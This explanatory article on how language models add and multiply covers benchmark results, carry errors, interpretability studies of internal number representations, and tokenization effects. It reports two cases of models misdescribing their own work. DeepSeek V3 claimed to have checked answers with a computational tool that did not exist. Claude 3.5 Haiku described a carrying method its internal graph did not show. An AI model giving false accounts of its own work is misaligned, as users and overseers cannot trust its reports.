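That zero is unreliable because the answer key was wrong. The exact product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, which has 18 digits. The JavaScript program that produced the key used 64-bit floating point, which keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it rounded the result. The check may therefore have rejected correct answers.

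Anand (2025) corrected the answer key for *LLM Mental Math* in a June 2026 update and asked newer models each of its seven multiplication questions five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. Seven questions are too few to show that any model is reliable.

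The test also doesn't measure what a model can do without intermediate steps. Anand doesn't report the reasoning or tool settings, and models often worked through the problem in their replies. OpenAI's o3-mini split 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 into smaller products and then split those again. DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had double-checked its results with a "reliable computational tool", but no such tool existed.

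### Products without written steps

Large models also differ greatly in accuracy when they have to answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on four-digit products with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 99.3 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, 98.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 96.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but 33.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 31.5 percent for GLM-4.7.

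Small models fail on much shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Their prompts contained only the problem and an equals sign, and a ten-token limit on replies left almost no room for intermediate steps.

| Model | Products answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
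| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% |

The smallest model here did best, judging by the number in each model's name, which usually gives its size in billions of weights. Qwen2.5-Math was not the most accurate, despite its training for mathematics. Accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. Gemma 4 E2B was right 40 percent of the time when multiplying two-digit numbers, 2.6 percent for three-digit numbers, and 0.8 percent when one number had three digits and the other four.

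Carries mattered too. For each long multiplication, the researchers counted the columns that pass a carry to the next. There are none in 40 × 22 = 880 and three in 99 × 55 = 5,445. At every size except the largest, three digits by four, products without carries were the easiest and those with more than two carrying columns were the hardest. The largest size had too few products without carries to compare.

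Wrong products tended to be close to the correct ones. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1 percent on average, or about 60 for a product of 5,445. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for random wrong digits. If the correct digit was 4, for instance, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. A carry that is wrong by 1, as in the close-carry errors in addition, turns an odd digit into an even one or the reverse, so such carries can't explain most of these errors. They may explain the errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places, where 64 and 85 percent of wrong digits were off by 1.

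The odd-even pattern was much weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may reflect something particular to Qwen's training.

### Predicting accuracy from the digits

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that a single number predicts fairly well how often a model will get a product right. They call it arithmetic load and calculate it as

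*C* = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

The load for 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Zeros make a product easier because any partial product involving a zero is zero. So 400 × 30 has a load of 5 × 2 = 10, while 412 × 37, with the same number of digits, has a load of 25.

Load, *C*, is a stand-in for the work in the school method. If one number has *s* non-zero digits and the other has *t*, there are *s* × *t* non-zero partial products. This is never more than (*s* + *t*)²/4, and *s* + *t* is never more than the total number of digits, so there are at most *C*/4 non-zero partial products. There are exactly *C*/4 when both numbers have the same length and contain no zeros. For example, two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64 and 16 partial products. Load ignores carries, but more complicated measures that counted them barely improved predictions.

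They wrote 10,000 products in digits and also presented them as pictures and, for some models, as audio. Some tests used number words as well. For each model and format they fitted a logistic curve, which turns load into a probability of a correct answer:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bC*))

For GPT-5.4 reading typed digits, the fit gave *a* = 11.08 and *b* = −0.161. At a load *C* of 64, *a* + *bC* is about 0.75, which gives a 68 percent probability of a correct answer. The table applies the fitted curves to products of two typed numbers that contain no zeros.

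| Model | Load at which accuracy falls to 50% | Three-digit numbers (load 36) | Four-digit numbers (load 64) | Five-digit numbers (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |

The curves are smoothed, so individual percentages are approximate. For most models, load accounts for about half or more of the variation between right and wrong answers, but for Qwen3-VL-235B it accounts for less than 40 percent. The paper doesn't give the reasoning or tool settings for the commercial models. These models fail almost completely on five-digit numbers, as one would expect from models that write out few or no intermediate steps.

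The format mattered less than the load. On separate checks, models read the numbers with over 99 percent accuracy in every format, so most mistakes came from the calculation. Pictures of typed digits were usually almost as easy as text. Pictures of number words were harder for some models, and Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50 percent at a load of 51 instead of 70.

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, the limit of the original test. It took more than an hour on each format, while other models took minutes, and produced at least ten times as many tokens, so it was probably writing out many intermediate steps. When the researchers extended the test to a load of 400, its accuracy began to fall at about 360, for products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970.

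Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 5 of 35 answers wrong in Anand's test, where the hardest product has a load of only 324. The two tests may have allowed the model different amounts of intermediate working.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the strongest models got more than half of multiplication problems right at up to eight digits. Smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at 15, although addition was still manageable at that length.

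## What happens inside a model when it adds or multiplies?

Wrong carries and shifted operands show where models go wrong, but they don't explain how the same models get other sums right. With an open model, one whose developer has published the weights, researchers can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer. These numbers are hard to interpret because each layer produces thousands of them for each token, none of them labeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do.

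### Reading values, then changing them

Researchers often start by training a probe to predict something, such as the answer, from the model's internal values at one layer and position. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using short problems such as 226 − 68. The probes could predict the answer only at the last position, the equals sign, and only from about the middle layer onward.

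A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change some internal values and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two problems, say 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and store the internal values from the second. They then rerun the first problem with one component's output replaced by the stored one. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component affects the answer. In a knockout test, they set a component's output to zero or to its average over many problems, which removes whatever it contributed to the problem being tested.

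In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy the operands and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When they kept only the components that mattered and replaced the outputs of all others with averages, the model retained 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

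### Numbers as waves

Several research groups have found that networks represent numbers partly as waves, whose values repeat at regular intervals. A wave with period *T* turns a number *n* into two values:

cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand that goes round once every *T* numbers. With a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 all land on the same point, so this wave gives the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. With a period of 100, the hand moves only 3.6 degrees per number, so this wave barely separates 36 from 37. But it puts 36 and 86 on opposite sides of the circle, which gives the number's rough size.

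To add two numbers, a network can add their angles. For 36 + 59 = 95:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

The slow wave alone would give the answer if the network's values were exact. But an error of 10 degrees on the circle with period 100 shifts the answer by almost 3, while the same error on the circle with period 10 shifts it by less than 0.3. The network therefore uses the slow wave to find the approximate size of the answer and the fast waves to make it precise, without carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens.

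### A small network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

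By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that the network had learned. It turns *a* and *b* into sines and cosines at five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where *k* is the number of times the wave goes round the circle over 113 numbers. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, the attention and feed-forward layers combine the waves by a school trigonometry formula:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

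A matching formula gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a sum over the five frequencies:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores 5 if all five waves count equally. One wave would not be enough to pick out the correct answer clearly. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the wave with *k* = 14, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost a full turn of 113. But it scores −0.99 on the wave with *k* = 35, and only about 1.4 over all five waves.

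When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing the other 95 percent instead improved performance slightly. They also found that the wave procedure formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights, removed the network's memorised answers.

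Small networks don't always learn this procedure. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime number turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Multiplying 6 by 5 is therefore the same as multiplying 3³ by 3⁵, and adding the exponents gives 3⁸. Since the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁸ equals 3², which is 2, the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. Multiplication had looked different from addition at first because it seemed to need waves of every frequency.

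### A helix in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models trained on general text, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each number and each answer is a single token in these models. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent.

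The researchers found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's internal values. To describe those values, they combined these waves with a wave of period 100, chosen partly because people write numbers in base 10, and a straight line that rises with the number. The sine and cosine for each period trace a circle, and adding the rising line turns the circle into a helix, like a spiral staircase. Their description has nine parts, the line and a sine and cosine for each of the four periods, while GPT-J's own lists have 4,096 values.

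To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first operand and then patched in values for the right one. At the best layer, the model's own values raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 units. Values calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, and values calculated from a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a four-stage method, called the Clock algorithm, that GPT-J uses to add two numbers. The model first represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the prompt. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer token.

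Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the same trigonometry formula as the small network, but they couldn't isolate that calculation, which is the most important step in their account. The helix for the sum explained Llama 3.1 8B less well than it explained the other two models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

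### Neurons that follow rough rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied the same kind of sum but looked at single neurons, the intermediate values inside a feed-forward layer. A neuron activates when its input matches a certain pattern, and then raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for Llama 3 8B to answer correctly.

Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when the digits fit a pattern. The researchers assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one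 such rule.

Together the rules can give the answer, though no single rule does. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, and a second raises those of all numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 gain from both. A third neuron that raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160 puts 158 ahead.

The knockout tests support this picture. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit its rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. It stayed above zero because other rules still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons of several types whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

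The problems the model got wrong matched slightly more rules on average than those it got right, so a shortage of matching rules does not explain the errors. Some neurons stayed inactive when their rule applied, or gave the right token too small a boost, which made the total push towards the correct answer a little weaker on the problems it got wrong. Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training showed the same kind of mechanism from early on, with no sign that it had replaced a different method.

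### The same neurons in other settings

These experiments used bare sums. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same neurons also work when a calculation appears in a word problem or in Python code. Format strongly affected accuracy, with Llama 3 8B getting 96.9 percent of multiplications right in code, 75.4 percent in symbols and 65.3 percent in word problems.

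The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats and kept those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve almost all of the model's performance, and removing them severely damaged it. When the model solved a problem in another format but not in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the values of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

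The repairs show that the formats share a way of representing answers, but not that they compute them in the same way. The copied values come from late layers of a run that had already got the same calculation right, so some of them probably encode the answer itself. The neurons' roles also matched only partly. On average, 31 percent of the neurons had exactly the same set of rules in all three formats.

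*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a shared calculation and also connects the neurons with the waves. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the internal sum from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered with that sum. For the months questions the model got wrong, the copied value still gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so many of those errors came from converting the sum back to a month.

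Layer 18's contribution to these sums comes mostly from 28 neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 percent to 24 percent, while removing every other neuron in that layer's feed-forward part cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the combined output of each group represents the position of 22 on that group's circle. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model more often chose neighbouring numbers, such as 21 or 23 instead of 22.

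### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, but researchers at Anthropic also traced an addition through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes their method in detail. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers. It is made of 30 million artificial neurons, called features, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer.

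For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One works with rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, then to one for a sum near 92. The other path works with last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, then to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

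This method needs no explicit carry, but even when the last digit is certain, the estimate must be less than 5 away from the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85, the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including "carried the 1". The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, while training separately shapes how it adds. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

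The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no visible sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which confirms that the feature affects the last digit.

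Lindsey and colleagues warn that their graphs describe the replacement model, which copies Claude imperfectly. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### Carries that are almost 1

Numbers below 100 fit in one token, but longer numbers usually don't, and then the model has to work out what the lower digits carry into the one it is writing. *The Shape of Addition* examines this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba that uses one token per digit. The researchers gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

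Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the potential Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

The model's estimate is noisy, and the model makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. From the error rates, the researchers estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. An error is very unlikely at a potential of 1.51, because the estimate would have to move by about ten times the typical noise. At 0.90 the estimate reaches 1 about 2 percent of the time, and at 0.98 about 34 percent. The observed errors are likewise frequent near whole numbers and rare in between, and the fitted curve accounts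 for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate.

This matches the close carries that Bie and colleagues found to be error-prone. When two numbers are added, a column that totals 9 with its incoming carry gives a potential between 0.9 and 1, and one that totals 10 gives a potential between 1 and 1.1. In Bie and colleagues' formula, all close carries are equally risky, but under the noise account a potential of 0.98 is much riskier than one of 0.90. A run of columns that each total 9 would be especially risky, because each additional 9 brings the potential closer to 1.

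The researchers also changed the model's internal values directly. When they shifted the values along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, the model's digit changed from 4 to 5. Cases near the boundary needed a smaller shift. In another test, they used probes to read the column total and the carry potential, and overrode the model's digit when it conflicted with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. A simpler version of the correction reached 96.0 percent when given the true carry, but only 90.5 percent when given the true column total, so the estimated carry causes most of the errors.

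An adder in a chip avoids this problem because its designers leave a gap between the voltages for 0 and 1. But the digits further to the right can put a carry potential anywhere, including 0.99 or 1.01, so even a little noise will sometimes cause an error.

### Multiplication errors

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noise account also explains errors in multiplication, which ends with adding partial products. They calculated carry potentials for all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers and compared them with Qwen3.5-2B's errors. The errors did not follow the predicted pattern, and the best-fitting noise curve predicted the error rate worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74).

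One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are larger and vary more. The potential stays below 3 when adding three numbers, but it reaches 17 for 99 × 99. The model also has to get the partial products right before any carry matters, and errors in those products can occur away from a boundary.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. For products of up to two digits by two, the model got 66.6 percent right, and 94 percent of the wrong tens digits had the correct parity. The pattern also held for the harder three-digit numbers, where the model got only 26.5 percent right but 91 percent of the wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity.

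Waves may explain why a model can get a digit wrong but its parity right. A digit's parity and its remainder when divided by 5 are enough to identify it, so a model could represent it with one wave of period 2 and another of period 5. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the tens digit is 9, which is odd and leaves a remainder of 4. If the model gets the first wave right but the second wrong, it will write 1, 3, 5 or 7. Bolton and colleagues also suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, but they studied only its answers and propose patching experiments as the next step. The explanation also has to account for models without this pattern. Llama 3.2 3B did not show it even when spaces between the digits forced it to use one token per digit, though its accuracy may have been too low for a pattern to appear.

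### Does this count as an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models learn an algorithm for addition. Nikankin and colleagues say that they use a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorised answers. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B on short sums, so they were describing much the same mechanisms, and their descriptions overlap. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 8 fires once in every ten numbers, which makes it part of a wave with period 10. A neuron that responds to a range of results resembles the peak of a slow wave. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons fit both accounts.

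Nanda and colleagues' small network comes closest to having a method that works for every input, since it applies one formula to all 12,769 pairs and anyone can check every answer. The language models' method has no comparable guarantee, and GPT-J, which uses it, gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

The method also doesn't extend automatically to longer numbers. The column rule handles another digit by repeating the same step, but a wave with period 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114. Feucht and colleagues saw a sign of this when they copied sums from months questions into addition problems and the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds in months questions, where sums are always small. To add long numbers, a model must also link one token's result to the next, and Qwen3-4B does this with the noisy carry.

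The evidence for all of these conclusions is limited. Most of it comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and from numbers that fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models with one token per digit might work differently. Several studies also selected problems the model had answered correctly, so they explain successes better than failures. None of the studies follows a 20-digit sum through a leading 2026 model, so those models may use a more precise version of the same method or something closer to the column rule.

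## How much does the way numbers are written matter?

When adding numbers, a language model has to carry from one token to the next, so its accuracy may depend on where its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, cuts a number. GPT-3's tokenizer built its vocabulary from strings that are common in text, so it could have a token for 710 but not for 711. Later tokenizers split numbers more consistently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

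### Three digits at a time

Tokenizers with three-digit tokens usually split a number from the left and put any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. Developers can also make them split from the right.

| Method | 1234567 becomes | 89012 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 123, 456, 7 | 890, 12 |
| Threes from the right | 1, 234, 567 | 89, 012 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 0, 1, 2 |

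Cutting numbers into three-digit tokens from the left puts the hundreds digit of 1234567 in the middle of a token (456) and the hundreds digit of 89012 at the end of one (890). The model has to combine that 5 with that 0, and the pairing changes when the length of either number changes. Cutting from the right lines up digits with the same place value. The model can add 567 and 012 to get 579, then 234 and 89 to get 323, and bring down the 1, which gives 1,323,579. This is the school method, except that each column runs from 0 to 999. The drawback is that there are a million possible pairs of three-digit groups to add, compared with a hundred pairs of single digits.

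Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect of digit grouping on two OpenAI models from March 2023. They gave each model 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, changed the grouping because the tokenizer makes each comma a separate token. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4, so the commas eliminated about nine in ten errors.

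Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas, so the models' familiarity with commas in long numbers didn't explain the gain. The extra tokens didn't explain it either, since separators between groups of digits counted from the left did not help.

When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of sums right if the answer was longer than both operands. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the answer has one more digit than the operands, so its groups (118, 315, 36) cover different place values from theirs (830, 208, 0). In nearly all the failures, GPT-3.5 wrote the first three digits correctly and got the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as the longer operand, it got 94 percent right, even though many of those operands differed in length and did not line up with each other. The mismatch between the answer and the operands seems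 to have caused most of the errors.

GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all the lost accuracy when it copied out the problem with commas before answering. The gap shrank in a later version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5 still does better on numbers whose number of digits is a multiple of three. Some developers have changed the tokenizer instead. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of digits starting from the right, and cites Singh and Strouse's finding as the reason.

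### Single digits

Splitting numbers into tokens from the right solves the alignment problem, but single digits may still be easier to learn. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion weights from scratch on sums and products of numbers with up to eight digits. They compared tokens of one, two and three digits, all split from the right. Single digits gave the best accuracy, both at the training lengths and at longer ones. Larger models did better with two- and three-digit tokens than smaller models did, but were never clearly more accurate with them than with single digits.

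Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) offer an explanation in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. Training corrects a model one output token at a time. If 578 is one token, the model has to get all three digits right in a single forward pass, and when it is wrong, the correction doesn't show which digit was wrong. If each digit is a token, every digit gets its own correction. To test this, they trained small transformers on three-digit addition and separately varied how the operands and the answer were split into tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models of each kind.

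| Operands written as | Answer written as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that it matters how the answer is split into tokens, but hardly matters how the operands are. Their training curves support this, since models that wrote the answer in single digits learned quickly and reliably however the operands were split. The accuracy of the best models supports it less clearly, because splitting either the operands or the answer into digits was enough to bring accuracy close to 100 percent.

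Longer tokens may also have an advantage. Bie and colleagues saw more misalignment errors overall in models with one token per digit, and suggest that longer tokens could reduce such errors if they were all the same length. Singh and Strouse found that when numbers were written with commas, nearly all of GPT-3.5's remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where the carry from the next token arrives. Longer tokens leave fewer boundaries for carries to cross, since a 30-digit number has 29 boundaries between single-digit tokens and nine between three-digit tokens.

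Comparisons between commercial models can't show how much it matters how numbers are split into tokens, because those models also differ in many other ways. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning and found that only 11 reported how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

### Lowest digit first

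Baeumel and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the digits reversed, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. In that order, each carry is already available when the model needs it. In the usual order, the hundreds digit depends on the lower columns, but training at that point rewards only the hundreds digit, so the model learns about the lower columns only to the extent that this improves the digit it is writing. With reversed digits, probes found almost no trace of the second answer digit before the first was written in models that wrote one digit at a time. In the usual order, probes could read the second digit at that point 29 percent of the time in models that received single digits and 69 percent in models that received whole numbers, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

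Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained one-layer transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit, with the answer written either in the usual order or reversed. For 57257 × 2, these answers are 114514 and 415411. With three attention heads, accuracy was 89.8 percent in the usual order and 99.8 percent in the reversed order. Each head attended mainly to one digit of the longer number, so the model could use only three neighbouring digits at once, but a carry that runs through several columns depends on at least four. With the order reversed, the model could also use the answer digit it had just written.

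For multiplying two five-digit numbers, where many partial products fall into the same column, reversing the digits of the answer helped only when combined with more layers or written intermediate steps, and it made division worse.

| Change to the one-layer model | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Reversed answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Reversed answer and more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |

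No single digit order suits every operation. Long division starts from the highest digit, so reversing the answer forces the model to begin with the digit from the last step.

Yang and colleagues doubt that easier carrying is the main benefit of reversal in addition. They found that padding the shorter number with zeros, as in 653 + 049, improved accuracy on longer numbers about as much as reversing the digits did, and that doing both added little. Padding lines the digits up but doesn't make any carry available earlier. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the numbers always had the same length, so alignment can't explain the gain from reversal. Reversal probably helps both by aligning the digits and by making carries available earlier, and which matters more depends on whether the lengths vary.

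### Which digits belong together

Attention compares the content of different positions without regard to their order, so developers give the network position information. In the simplest scheme, the network adds a list of numbers, set in training, to each token's embedding, with a different list for each position in the text. These positions count from the start of the text, so they don't show which column a digit belongs to. With one token per digit, the ones digits of 653 + 49 are three tokens apart, but those of 653 + 149 are four apart. Yang and colleagues found that rotary embeddings, the position scheme used in the Llama models, led small models to learn a shortcut tied to the lengths they had trained on.

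McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that keeping track of columns was harder for a transformer than the addition itself. They added Abacus embeddings, which label each digit by its position within its operand or the answer. They also wrote numbers with the lowest digit first, so label 1 means ones, label 2 tens and label 3 hundreds. During training, the labels instead start at a random point between 1 and 100, so that the network also trains the high labels it needs for long numbers.

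Researchers trained 16-layer models on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, which took one graphics processor a day. On sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, Abacus embeddings alone gave 92.9 percent accuracy. Feeding the input into every layer again and running the same layers more than once raised this to 99.1 percent. The models could add numbers with up to 120 digits. Multiplication was near-perfect for numbers with up to 15 digits, but the model had trained on those lengths.

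Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed a similar method independently. It gives the same label to every digit in a column, and the starting label is again random in training. For 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer, so the model reads 653 + 049 and writes 2070. If the labels start at 6, they are:

| Column | First operand | Second operand | Answer | Label |
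|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tens | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | none | 0 | 5 |

Over several training runs, models trained on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95 percent on 200-digit sums. Models trained on up to 10 digits stayed above 95 percent until 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 digits until 135. The method may work beyond 200 digits, because the researchers had provided labels only for numbers up to that length. In another experiment, models reached 500 digits, but they needed training on sums of up to 160 digits.

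An older technique writes the labels into the text, so that 653 becomes a0b6c5d3. This doubles the length of the input, and the model must also produce the labels in its answer. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it worked less well than coupled positions on long numbers.

Multiplication has proved harder to extend to longer numbers. Position coupling also worked for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one. For two long numbers, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho and Cha, 2024) reports success at two to three times the training length, but the model had to write out intermediate steps.

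With both methods, a person works out which digits belong in the same column and builds this into the input. The network still has to learn single-digit sums and carrying, but not alignment.

### Room for the carry

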